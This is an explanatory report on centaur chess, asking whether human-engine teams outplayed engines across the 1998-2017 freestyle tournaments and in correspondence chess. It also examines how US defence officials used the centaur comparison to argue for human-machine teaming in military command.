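# Centaur Chess and the Future of Human–AI Command

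## What is centaur chess, and why do military planners cite it?

Centaur chess is a form of chess in which a human and one or more computer programs play as a team, with the human making the final choice of each move. It is named after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. The programs, called engines, choose moves by searching through possible continuations and scoring how good each one looks. Engines playing alone have long been better than any person, so much of the interest in centaur chess lies in whether a human partner adds anything.

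The idea of centaur chess came soon after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In June 1998, Kasparov played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with engines running beside the board for both players. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* reports that each player had an hour per game, could consult an engine at the click of a mouse, and could use databases of past games in two of the six games. The match ended 3–3.

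At León, two grandmasters competed with the same kind of help. Freestyle chess, which came later, does not require this. Its tournaments are open to humans, engines and centaurs, and entrants may use any help they can find. A series of these tournaments ran online from 2005 to 2008. A later one, the Freestyle Battle of 2014, had 30 entrants and a prize fund of $20,000. Sixteen entrants always played as centaurs, two relied entirely on engines, and the rest switched between these approaches.

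### One move from start to finish

*The Freestyle Battle 2014*, by the event's director, Nickel (2014), describes a decision that shows what a centaur does and how it can go wrong. On 22 February 2014, Erdogan Günes, playing Black, reached his 34th move against William Fuller. Both players were centaurs, and each had 90 minutes for the game plus 15 seconds per move.

An engine lists candidate moves, each with a predicted continuation, the search depth, and an evaluation measured roughly in pawns, positive if White is better and negative if Black is. Black's two main options here were to move a rook to a4, which would lead to a queen exchange and a level endgame, and to give check with the queen on h4 and keep attacking. Several engines evaluated both moves at or near 0.00, a draw, so Günes had little reason from the list to prefer either.

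This is where the human has something to do. Nickel lists six ways in which a person can steer engines:

- deciding how much time to spend on a move;
- analysing critical lines more deeply;
- setting the engine to study one line or several;
- running different engines side by side;
- choosing between moves that the engines rate equally;
- applying general knowledge of chess structures.

Günes spent three and a half minutes, trusted the evaluations, and moved the rook. The game drifted into an equal ending.

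The queen check would have won. In tests after the game, Stockfish needed about three minutes to find it, Rybka five, Komodo seven and Deep Fritz eleven. Houdini, one of the most popular engines in the tournament, took 80 minutes to rate the check as even slightly better for Black, which is most of a player's time for the whole game. The winning line includes a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears only about ten moves later, so engines searching from the original position discarded the line too early.

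A much quicker way to find the answer was to enter the queen check and the next few obvious moves on the analysis board, then let Stockfish search from there. It shows the sacrifice in about half a minute, with an evaluation of −1.14. Half a minute later the evaluation is −2.18, an advantage of more than two pawns. The person only has to suspect that the line deserves a closer look and point the engine at it, without calculating anything. Günes's opponent, Fuller, had seen on his own screen how strong the check was, because Komodo was analysing it there while Günes was still thinking.

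The engines list moves and evaluations. The human then probes the lines that look promising or suspicious, compares how different engines evaluate them, and chooses a move. Günes had every tool he needed but misjudged where to look.

### Measuring strength

Comparing a centaur with an engine requires a common scale. Chess uses the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

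expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 40 points the exponent is −0.1, and 10 to that power is about 0.794, which gives 1/1.794, or 0.557. The same steps for larger gaps give:

| Rating gap (d) | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score per game | Points expected from 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.794 | 0.557 | about 56 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.760 | about 76 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.909 | about 91 |

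Equal players have a rating gap of zero and an expected score of one half. The expected score differs from the chance of winning because draws count towards it, and most games between strong engines and centaurs are drawn. After 18 of the 29 rounds in 2014, centaurs had played 96 games against engines, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. They scored 53.5 points, or 0.557 per game, which matches the expected score for a rating gap of 40 points. The centaurs' lead was small, and as Nickel pointed out, they had the white pieces, and therefore the first move, in 54 of the games.

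A rating is meaningful only within the pool of players whose games produced it, so a figure from a list of engines cannot be compared directly with one from a list of humans. A rating also averages results across opponents, so it can hide a weakness that only one opponent knows how to exploit.

### From the chessboard to the Pentagon

Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, did the most to bring the centaur chess comparison into American defence policy. He was the leading figure in the Third Offset, which RAND (2021) describes as a strategy for using new technologies to offset the recent military advances of China and Russia. It was called the third because it followed two earlier American attempts to make up for the Soviet advantage in numbers, with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s.

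Chess was part of Work's case by April 2015, when he spoke at the Army War College. He drew on *Average Is Over*, a book by the economist and chess player Tyler Cowen. According to Pellerin (2015), in *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*, the lesson was that a person and a machine together always beat either one alone. (Pellerin's report has "three-play chess", apparently a mishearing of "freestyle".) Work then turned directly to command, asking where the military would accept autonomous decisions and where it would want a person in the loop.

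Work told the better-known version that November at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. He argued that Kasparov's loss in 1997 mattered less than a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat a field of grandmasters and supercomputers. Kasparov had credited their success to a good process for working with the machines. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript, the story illustrates only one of Work's five "building blocks", human-machine collaboration, in which a machine helps people make better decisions faster. Others included learning machines that respond to cyberattacks and fast missiles, and autonomous weapons. Work also argued, separately from the chess result, for keeping people involved because automated systems run on algorithms built from old data, while a thinking adversary keeps changing its strategy.

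Work called this "human-machine teaming". Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015) connected his phrase to the chess term "centaur", as did Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that Work had once led. Two days after the speech, Scharre used the term "centaur warfighting" in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015) and wrote that hybrid teams were the best in chess and "will be the best in combat as well". He later developed this argument in a law-journal article and in his book *Army of None* (2018).

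The claim became broader as people repeated it. Work's November story concerned one tournament. That same month, Jason Matheny, who directed the US intelligence community's research agency, cited a "popular theory" that a mediocre player with a mediocre engine can beat any grandmaster and any top engine. Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015) cited the 2005 result as evidence. One tournament can show that such a win is possible, but it cannot support a claim about every grandmaster and every engine, let alone a forecast about combat.

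Even so, the image has lasted. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* applied Scharre's concept to strategic planning. Critics have adapted it too. In *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* (2023), Sparrow and Henschke expected that AI systems would come to direct human soldiers, and compared the result to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body.

A more recent example comes from research on wargames, the simulated conflicts that militaries use to train and to test plans. Black and Darken (2024), of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, want to build software agents that learn by trial and error in simulated combat. These agents could one day help staffs generate and compare courses of action, the military term for the alternative plans presented to a commander. Black and Darken cite Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* for the view that human intuition and machine calculation together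 often produced stronger play than either alone. They caution that real conflicts are less predictable than games with fixed rules, and they report Kasparov's observation that the human partner moved towards "quality control" as engines improved. They do not mention that the centaurs' advantage over engines later dwindled, which matters a good deal to anyone who uses chess as a reason to build human–machine teams.

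### Three questions that the comparison runs together

In this report, a planner is an AI system that proposes or selects military courses of action, much as an engine proposes or selects moves in chess. Human planners are called "staff" or "officers". Hybrid command is an arrangement in which people can change or reject a planner's recommendation before anyone carries it out. Some existing systems don't meet this definition. *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015) describes Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one that "essentially takes over", working out for itself which incoming missiles will land on empty ground and can be left alone.

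An exploit is a repeatable way for an opponent to make a strong system choose badly. The missed queen check was not an exploit, because Fuller did nothing to cause the error and could not have counted on it happening again. It would have been one if he had found a type of position that Günes's engines misjudged every time and had steered the game there on purpose. Nickel lists something close to this among the centaurs' strengths, saying that a centaur who knows which engine it faces can aim at that engine's supposed weaknesses.

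With these terms in hand, the centaur comparison comes apart into three separate questions.

The question of performance is whether a person makes the team stronger, and the 2005 story seems to answer it. Stronger here means better average results against a range of opponents, which an Elo rating estimates.

Average results are a poor guide to whether a person can catch an opponent exploiting an engine. Suppose an engine is rated 400 points above an opponent and should score 0.91 points a game against them, but the opponent has found a trick that wins nearly every time. The engine would still do as well against everyone else, and its rating might hardly change. In war, that one opponent may be the only one that matters. A person working with an AI planner would have to notice that the enemy was misleading it, which is a different skill from finding better plans under normal conditions.

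Deputy Secretary Work treated human responsibility for lethal force as settled, without reference to results. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a 2016 speech in Brussels, he said that humans would always make the decisions on lethal force, "period". He made an exception for missile defence, where dozens of missiles might arrive too fast for anyone to sort through, but he did not base the principle on humans choosing targets better than machines do. Breaking Defense had already listed two separate reasons for the centaur's appeal: the military's unease about letting robots decide to kill, and the hope that the combined team would fight better.

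The answers can differ because a human partner can hinder as well as help. Nickel found that centaurs spent time operating their engines, made slips in entering and reading moves, and sometimes interrupted a search that would have found the key move. An officer who checks every recommendation of a very good AI planner could slow it down and make its plans slightly worse on average, but still notice when the enemy is baiting it. Or the officer might miss the bait too, and remain at the post because the law or the public requires a human to answer for the decision. Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea* summarised the human's part in Scharre's centaur as fail-safe, moral compass and overseer. All three roles could remain after the human stops improving the average plan, though assigning someone as the fail-safe does not ensure that they will be good at it.

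## Did human–engine teams really outplay engines?

The two amateurs in Robert Work's story won a single tournament, in June 2005. Other people had been testing human–engine teams for years before that, and seven more tournaments in the same series followed. We can therefore check the claim that such teams beat engines against a fair number of games.

### Early tests

Ingo Althöfer, a mathematician at the University of Jena, ran a series of experiments called 3-Hirn ("three-brain"). Two chess programs each proposed a move, and an amateur player chose between them when they differed. Althöfer (2000) reports that an amateur could raise the strength of programs much better than himself "by more than a class". A class is usually 200 rating points, which is a large gain given that the amateur never suggested a move. Some of the gain may have come from having a second program, since if the two programs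 make mistakes in different positions, the amateur can avoid one program's mistake by choosing the other's move.

In August 2000, Althöfer staged a match in Jena to test whether a grandmaster with a slow computer could outplay a program running alone on a fast one. This is the relevant comparison for the centaur claim because it sets a team against an engine.

Kasparov and Topalov both had engines in their 1998 match at León, so it did not test whether a human–engine team could outplay an engine alone. After they tied 3–3, Kasparov won a five-minute playoff in which neither player had time to use a computer. Polhill (1998), in the newspaper column *CHESS*, called the match "utterly futile" and thought the playoff had produced the only decent chess. A tie between the world's top-ranked player and a challenger fits the idea that engines narrow the gap between people, but six games are too few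 to establish it.

### The PAL/CSS tournaments, 2005–2008

The freestyle series was named after its sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele*, which organised it on the Playchess server. Most of the tournaments had a main event of eight or nine rounds, from which eight or ten entrants qualified for a final. In 2005 the final stage consisted of knock-out matches, but later finals were usually round robins, in which every finalist plays all the others. The usual time limit was 60 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move.

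Unaided engines entered alongside the centaurs, and their results varied widely:

| Event | Time per player | Unaided engines in the main event | Unaided engines in the final stage | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2005 | 60 min + 15 s per move | Dieb Fritz 6th, Hydra 24th, of 43 | Dieb Fritz lost in the quarter-finals | ZackS |
| Second, 2006 | 45 min + 5 s per move | Vvarkey 1st, with 7.5 out of 8 | Four of the eight finalists; Rybka 3rd | Zor_champ |
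| Sixth, 2007 | 60 min + 15 s per move | Mission Control 1st, with 6.5 out of 8 | Mission Control 6th of 10, with 4 out of 9 | Rajlich |

*Freestyle* (Nickel, 2008) lists the champions of the first seven events as ZackS, Zor_champ, Rajlich, Xakru, Flying Saucers, Rajlich again and Ibermax. Zor_champ is the hardest to classify as a human–engine team or an engine alone. Its moves came mainly from Hydra, a machine with special-purpose chess hardware that the PAL Group was developing, and in 2005 Hydra had played under the same name with no human involvement. But in June 2007 Nickel wondered whether an engine-only player would become champion "for the first time", so he evidently did not count Zor_champ as engine-only.

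Centaurs therefore have the better record in titles, but not in the main events. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half of the 112 entrants in the sixth event let an engine play automatically. Five of the ten qualifiers were also engine-only, roughly what one would expect if having a human on the team made no difference. The winner, Mission Control, was the engine Rybka running on 32 processors.

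Three weeks later, in the final, four teams finished above Mission Control by a point and a half or more. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes how one of them, Nick Carlin's team Flyingfatman, beat it in the first round. Carlin's team steered the game into a sharp opening line and then played a fairly new move that was missing from the engine's opening book, its store of prepared moves. The engine kept playing quickly when the position called for a long search. Three moves later, Carlin's team found a bishop move that depended on a sacrifice six moves further on, too deep for the engine to have seen in time. Mission Control drew its games against the other three teams that finished above it.

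Finals suited this kind of work because the players knew who their opponents would be and could prepare for them, whereas in the main event Nickel had faced Mission Control without knowing whether it was an engine or a centaur. Time also mattered, and the engines did best in the second event, which had the shortest time limit in the series. Nickel, in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, said the organisers would probably restore the longer limit so that people could play "a more constructive role". From the seventh event, the organisers also banned automatic play and required someone to enter each move by hand, mainly because of crashes and lost connections. The results should be read knowing that the organisers wanted humans to have something to do.

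The labels "centaur" and "engine" were also applied loosely. Carlin played the first six rounds of the sixth main event as engine-only and then switched to centaur play. Klosterfrau, who shared second place in the final, made his own decisions in only two of his nine games and otherwise relied on his engine and a strong opening book. Counting him as a centaur credits human judgement during play for results that owed more to preparation.

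Draws had become more common by the eighth event, in April 2008. ChessBase, which ran the server, reported that 55% of games in the main event were draws, up from about 50% in earlier events with the same time limit. The share of games that ended within 30 moves, most of them drawn, had doubled to 20%.

### How ZackS won

ZackS was Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two men in their twenties from New Hampshire. They were ordinary club players, with US Chess ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. They won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7, and ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) shows them winning the main event with 6.5 out of 8, a point ahead of everyone else. In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with another strong player and engines.

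Many spectators suspected that a grandmaster was secretly helping ZackS, the winning team. Some guessed Kasparov, who denied it in ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) and pointed out that the rules would have allowed it. The winners said no other player had helped them.

Stephen and Cramton described how they worked in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary PCs and mostly ran the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they picked about three candidates, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man then explored different lines on his own, and when one of them found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. Among their main strengths, they counted knowing how each engine judged particular types of position and being able to see past the engines'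 search depth, which Günes failed to do in his 2014 game.

Much of the work took place before the games. Stephen had already played more than 10,000 engine games on the server. For the decisive third game against Dobrov, the pair chose an opening that Stephen had tested there hundreds of times, including a 16th move he had found in a correspondence game. Because each move added seconds to their clock, they had more time at that point than at the start. At move 23 they passed over the engines' almost unanimous first choice and played a queen move that fitted their idea of what Dobrov needed to do.

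They were also nearly knocked out in the quarter-finals by Rentner2, a team led by the international master Jörg Blauert. They thought they were probably lost in the second game, and in the third they argued over a promising position and lost their advantage. They went through by winning the fourth.

Their later results were good, though less remarkable. In July 2007 ZackS was 33rd on Nickel's freestyle rating list, rated 2616 from 65 games, while Rajlich was rated 2740. That 124-point gap gives the weaker side an expected score of about 0.33 per game. ZackS finished 54th in the sixth main event, although Cramton, playing under another name, reached the final of the eighth. Nickel thought the 2005 title might have been "a piece of luck", which seems fair, though the team was also capable.

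### Kasparov's claim about process

In a 2010 essay, Kasparov drew a general lesson from the ZackS result, writing that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer. In his 2017 book, he added that the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers had made up for their grandmaster opponents' superior understanding of chess. His first reaction had been more cautious; according to Nickel, Kasparov treated the win as an exception in his magazine column at the time.

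The evidence for the part about grandmasters is more direct. In the knock-out stage, ZackS won short matches against all three of its opponents, who were titled players with engines. Two club players could clearly direct engines well enough to win at that level, which is surprising even if luck helped.

The comparison with a strong computer rests mostly on the standings of the main event, where Hydra's unaided 16-processor version scored 3.5 out of 8. A 32-processor version with some human help scored only 4, but its operators had installed new and partly untested software two days earlier. Dieb Fritz is a better comparison because it ran versions of the two engines ZackS used, on a much faster machine and without human intervention. It scored 5 out of 8, a point and a half behind ZackS, and then lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer. This agrees with Kasparov's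 claim, but a gap of a point and a half over eight games, against partly different opponents, could easily be due to chance.

The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the process. Unlike Dieb Fritz, ZackS had two people, several engines, a well-tested set of openings and a method for combining them, and nobody replayed the tournament with one of these removed. Calling the pair "weak" is misleading, because they were weak at chess but very experienced with engines.

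Only three of the first seven Freestyle champions had an international master or grandmaster on the team, and no grandmaster qualified from the sixth main event. According to Nickel's list, all seven champions had strong hardware, good opening books and advanced knowledge of engines. These results did not support the organisers' earlier conclusion, in ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), that the most powerful chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. The organisers reached that conclusion four days before ZackS won the final, because six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with engines.

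### Judging the moves instead of the results

A tournament produces only a few results but thousands of moves, so another approach is to measure how good the moves were. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, did this in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, using the engine Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, to evaluate the moves. He compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by engines in other events of the same period. Each performance covered at least 100 moves.

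One of his measures was the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice. Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. If the two groups had matched equally often, freestyle entrants would have taken about 50 of the top 100.

Regan also measured average error, which is how many pawns worse each move was than Stockfish's preferred move, averaged over all moves. He calculated it both in raw form and with errors scaled down in positions where one side was already ahead. On both versions, freestyle did "not quite break even" with the engines.

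The measures can disagree because matching counts only how often a player departs from the judge's choice, while average error also includes how much each departure loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one player matches 65 moves out of 100 and loses 0.1 of a pawn on each of the other 35, for an average error of 0.035 pawns per move. A second player matches only 55 but loses 0.04 of a pawn on each of the other 45, for an average error of 0.018. The second player loses about half as much despite agreeing with the judge less often. Average error is closer to what people usually mean by playing well, though neither measure is the same as winning.

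Regan traced the engines' good results on the error measure to one set of matches run by the testing group CEGT. Engines in those matches had 120 minutes for their first 40 moves. A freestyle team on the usual time limit had 70, including the seconds added per move, so the error comparison partly measures the effect of extra time.

The choice of engine used to evaluate the moves also matters. Regan's 2010 version of the study used Rybka 3, which may have favoured moves suggested by the earlier versions of Rybka that many freestyle teams had used. Stockfish 4 reduced this problem, because only its predecessor, Glaurung, existed during the tournaments.

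A shallow search is harder to correct for. Regan's judging engine rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players did. It could record a team's strong idea as an error if the idea lay beyond that depth, and it might record nothing when a team missed one. Regan replied that a coarse net can still compare the density of particles in two bodies of water, even when most of the particles slip through. That works if the engine misses about as much in both groups, but it may miss more in the centaurs' games, since good centaurs are supposed to find deep ideas that engines overlook.

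Regan's freestyle group also included engines playing alone, because he counted the whole PAL/CSS series, in which many entrants were engines without human partners. His study is good evidence that freestyle chess was about as good as the best engine chess of its time, but weaker evidence that the humans were responsible for that quality.

### Which human skill counted

If club players could beat grandmasters once both had engines, ordinary chess skill must have lost much of its value. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* by following the same 112 people across three kinds of tournament. The players had no help in conventional chess and could consult engines in centaur chess. In engine chess, the engines chose every move, and the people only selected, tuned and managed them. The researchers estimated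 how strongly a player's human rating predicted a win, a draw or a loss, allowing for the opponent's rating, piece colour, age, the time limit and other factors.

| Format | Games in the analysis | Share of games drawn | Change in the chance of winning when a player's human rating is 183 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4,929 | 39% | up about 22 percentage points |
| Centaur | 905 | 54% | no detectable change |
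| Engine | 122 | 77% | no detectable change |

In centaur games, a higher human rating still reduced the risk of losing, but by an amount the researchers call negligible. The engine's rating did not predict results. Strong engines were free or cheap, so nearly everybody had one, and the differences between them were too small or too short-lived to decide many games. The finding therefore doesn't mean a bad engine would have done as well as a good one.

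A player's previous record in centaur or engine tournaments did predict results. A player one standard deviation better on this measure was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. In engine chess, such a player was 8.4 points less likely to lose, but the sample was small and this result was not statistically significant in a version of the analysis with only 74 games.

Krakowski and colleagues recognised that using past results to predict future results is somewhat circular, so they tried a measure that did not depend on winning, the number of different engines a player had used before. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. The number of games played made no difference, so practice alone does not seem to explain the skill.

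The researchers could not find a single source explaining exactly how people add value in engine chess, perhaps because competitors kept their settings secret. From tournament reports and online forums, they suggest that the skill includes choosing and adjusting an engine to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, preparing opening databases, and picking up ideas from other players. In centaur games, the skill was unrelated to a player's rating in human chess, and in engine games the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. The researchers could trace the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering, and only six had an official chess rating, averaging 1,994.

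Strong players gradually left centaur tournaments, where the average human rating fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014. Their absence is one alternative explanation for the main findings, but those findings also held in 2005–2008, before most of the decline. The researchers think strong players left because their skill no longer gave them an advantage.

The study explains how a pair like ZackS could beat grandmasters, and it supports Kasparov's view that handling the machine well is a separate skill. It does not show that centaurs were stronger than engines, because the centaur games in the sample were between teams of one person and one engine. That skill can decide such games even if neither team plays better than its engine would have played alone.

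## When did people stop adding strength to chess engines, and why?

Only games between centaurs and unaided engines can show directly whether the human partner adds strength. After the PAL/CSS series ended in 2008, two tournaments on the InfinityChess server, in 2014 and 2017, produced many such games. Centaurs had a small lead in 2014 and no measurable lead in 2017. Results from correspondence chess, whose players may use engines and have days to think about each move, cover a longer period and suggest that the human contribution declined more slowly.

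### The last measured lead

After 18 of the 29 rounds of the 2014 Freestyle Battle, centaurs had scored 55.7% against engines, a lead of about 40 rating points. To see whether chance could produce such a lead, we need to know how much single results vary. With 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses, the standard deviation of one game's result is

√((24 × 1² + 59 × ½²)/96 − 0.557²) ≈ 0.305

Dividing the per-game standard deviation by the square root of 96, the number of games, gives a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points. The centaurs scored 5.7 percentage points above even, or 1.8 standard errors, which is below the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. The 95% range for their true score runs from 49.6% to 61.8%, equivalent to anything from a tiny rating deficit to an advantage of 84 rating points. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the games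 as independent when a handful of engine entrants played many of them.

The lead also depended heavily on who moved first:

| Centaurs playing | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 64.8% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44.0% |

If the centaurs had played White in half their games and scored at the same rates with each color, their total would have been 54.4%, equivalent to a rating gap of about 31 points. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting a good opening and almost vanished when they didn't get one. Much of the human contribution in 2014 may therefore have come from preparation before the game.

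The centaurs' results also depended on which engine they faced. They scored 56% in 48 games against Stockfish, 69% in 13 against Houdini, and 50% in 30 against Cryptic, a private engine. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran Cryptic on machines with at least 16 processor cores, when most players had four or six. The centaurs' entire lead came from the other 66 games, but 30 games are too few to establish that Cryptic had caught up with them.

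Anson Williams, an English player with a team of helpers, won the tournament. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) gives his final score as 20.5 from 29 games, one point more than the runner-up. The final table doesn't separate centaur games from engine games, so this report uses the count after 18 rounds instead of a final total.

### No lead in 2017

InfinityChess offered another $20,000 in 2017, for the Ultimate Challenge Tour. By then 89% of games were ending in draws. The most detailed figures come from a participant, Juan Molina of Spain, who posted them on a computer-chess forum under his playing name, Ozymandias. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* lists every entrant's results after about 20 rounds, with centaur and engine games in separate rows. Molina corrected eight of the organisers' labels and changed some results that he blamed on lost connections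 or mouse slips.

Adding up his rows gives centaurs 209.5 points from 425 games, or 49.3%. Entries without the centaur label, which should all be engines, scored 534.5 from 1,063, or 50.3%. These results are against the whole field, but they also show how centaurs did against engines, because two centaurs playing each other always share one point and so average 50%. The three points by which centaurs fell short of 50% must have come entirely from games against engines. If the labels didn't affect the pairings, there were about 300 such games, and centaurs scored about 49% in them, which is indistinguishable from equality given a standard error of one percentage point.

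The three players at the bottom of the table account for the shortfall. Without them in either mode, centaurs scored 50.9% and engines 50.6%.

Some people played part of the tournament as centaurs and part with the engine playing alone. Nine played at least four games each way. Four of them had higher performance ratings (estimates of strength from one event's results) as centaurs, and five had higher ratings when the engine played alone. The samples are small and nobody assigned the modes at random, but the comparison shows no sign of a consistent human contribution.

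In a later thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias said that the event's organiser had responded to his corrections by deleting all the centaur labels from the database. He also objected to a change in the tie-break rule during the tournament, and to an entrant who tied for first with only the 17th-best performance. The tie-break dispute affects who deserved the prizes more than the comparison between centaurs and engines. The missing labels are a more serious problem because they make his count hard to check.

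Ozymandias still thought that a centaur played better than an engine, but by so little that the choice had become "more a question of style than one of strength". Another participant, Jef Kaan, maintained that he did better as a centaur. He had his own opening book, and at critical moments he consulted several engines and picked an aggressive move that fitted his hunch about an attack. Ozymandias looked at two of Kaan's wins and attributed them largely to the opponents' poor openings.

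The InfinityChess server has since closed, and no comparable tournament between centaurs and unaided engines seems to have followed. The common claim that a human now makes a top engine weaker is therefore an inference. It may well be true, since engines have improved much since 2017 and people still make mistakes. But in the 2017 results, centaurs and unaided engines were roughly equal, and those engines are now long out of date.

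### Draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence chess is a good place to look for evidence that people can still help engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines, and its world championship finals last for years. A contributor to a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, pointed out that an engine plays little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, whereas a person can use the extra time well.

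In each final, every player meets every other player once. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, has published the number of wins and draws in each of the first 32 finals. The percentages below are recalculated from those counts, which changes the figure for the 31st final from 90.9% to 89.0%.

| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
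| 5th | 1965–1968 | 132 | 49 | 37.1% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43.3% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 | 35.8% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54.4% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 71 | 67.6% |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 136 | 80 | 58.8% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 101 | 74.3% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 136 | 112 | 82.4% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 28th | 2013–2017 | 136 | 116 | 85.3% |
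| 29th | 2015–2018 | 136 | 123 | 90.4% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |

The share of draws in ICCF World Championship finals passed 50% in the final that began in 1999 and 80% in the one that began in 2010. Champions needed fewer wins as draws increased. Marjan Šemrl took the title with six wins in 16 games in *World Championship 24 Final*, Aleksandr Dronov with three wins in *World Championship 29 Final*, and Andrey Kochemasov with two in *World Championship 30 Final*.

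In the 32nd final, one player accounted for the fall in draws since the 30th, which otherwise looks like a partial recovery. Steffen Bock, who finished last, lost 13 of his 16 games. A contributor to the US Chess thread checked a couple of those losses with Stockfish, found the final positions even, and guessed that Bock had lost for reasons unrelated to chess. The other 16 players drew at least 116 of their 120 games against each other, or about 97%.

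Something similar happened in the final of the 23rd World Cup, another ICCF competition, which began in December 2024. In ICCF's July 2026 results, the last-placed player had six draws and six losses, with all of the losses for exceeding the time limit.

With so few wins, it is hard to decide a single champion. Three players shared the title in the 31st championship, and ten shared it in the 33rd, which ended in 2025.

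Correspondence players are now testing a way to score some draws differently from others. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, put the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments and announced a trial of a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist. The trial, a 78-game tournament with thirteen players, began on 15 November 2025. Under Rutar's system, a win is worth 5–0. A draw is worth 3–1 to the side with more material remaining, or 2–2 if neither side has more or the game ends before move 31. For instance, a rook against a knight is usually a draw and would count 3–1 for the side with the rook. The trial uses these points only to break ties.

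Readers of Nickel's article disagreed about the likely effect. Rutar hoped that White would stop choosing lifeless openings, since an equal draw would now count as a success for Black. One critic expected players to become even more cautious and avoid sacrificing material, because they would lose points if the game ended in a draw.

These figures show that correspondence players have nearly stopped beating one another. They do not measure what the human adds, because both sides have a human and an engine, and two people who contributed equally could still draw. A better sign of human skill is whether the same people keep winning. Dronov won the finals that began in 2007, 2011 and 2015, which a player who merely copied an engine would be unlikely to do in fields of 17. Having ten champions at once, however, suggests that differences in skill now hardly affect who wins.

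### What the players still found

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd final, recalled winning games a few years earlier by preparing new opening moves that the engines of the time undervalued.

In one game Edwards followed a line that an opening manual had covered in detail. At move 21 the book recommended castling, and the engines also recommended it because it kept White a pawn ahead. But castling led to a drawn endgame, since Black could block White's progress. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame that White could win. The engines couldn't calculate far enough ahead to distinguish the two endgames.

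Edwards beat the Russian correspondence champion, Evgeny Lobanov, in a 2017 tournament with another prepared move. The move appeared to lose a piece, both at first glance and in a shallow engine search, but it worked because of a bishop sacrifice four moves later. He called the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

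In his world championship final, by contrast, Edwards finished with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Against Sergey Osipov, he tried to use the human strength of long-term planning. The pawns were locked in a fixed structure, and Edwards wanted to lure one of Black's pawns down the board in stages before attacking on the other side. He needed the pawn to advance three more squares, and Black made the first of these moves only at move 71. Edwards thought he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He changed his plan, and the game ended in a draw at move 119.

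Edwards blames neural-network engines, which learn to evaluate positions from huge numbers of games instead of relying on rules that programmers wrote. Hal Terrie, a national master, explained in the US Chess thread that older engines tended to reject a sacrifice unless they could calculate how to win the material back. He said the newer ones have learned which kinds of sacrifice tend to succeed in the long run, so they can play them without calculating to the end. People used to help engines by finding such moves.

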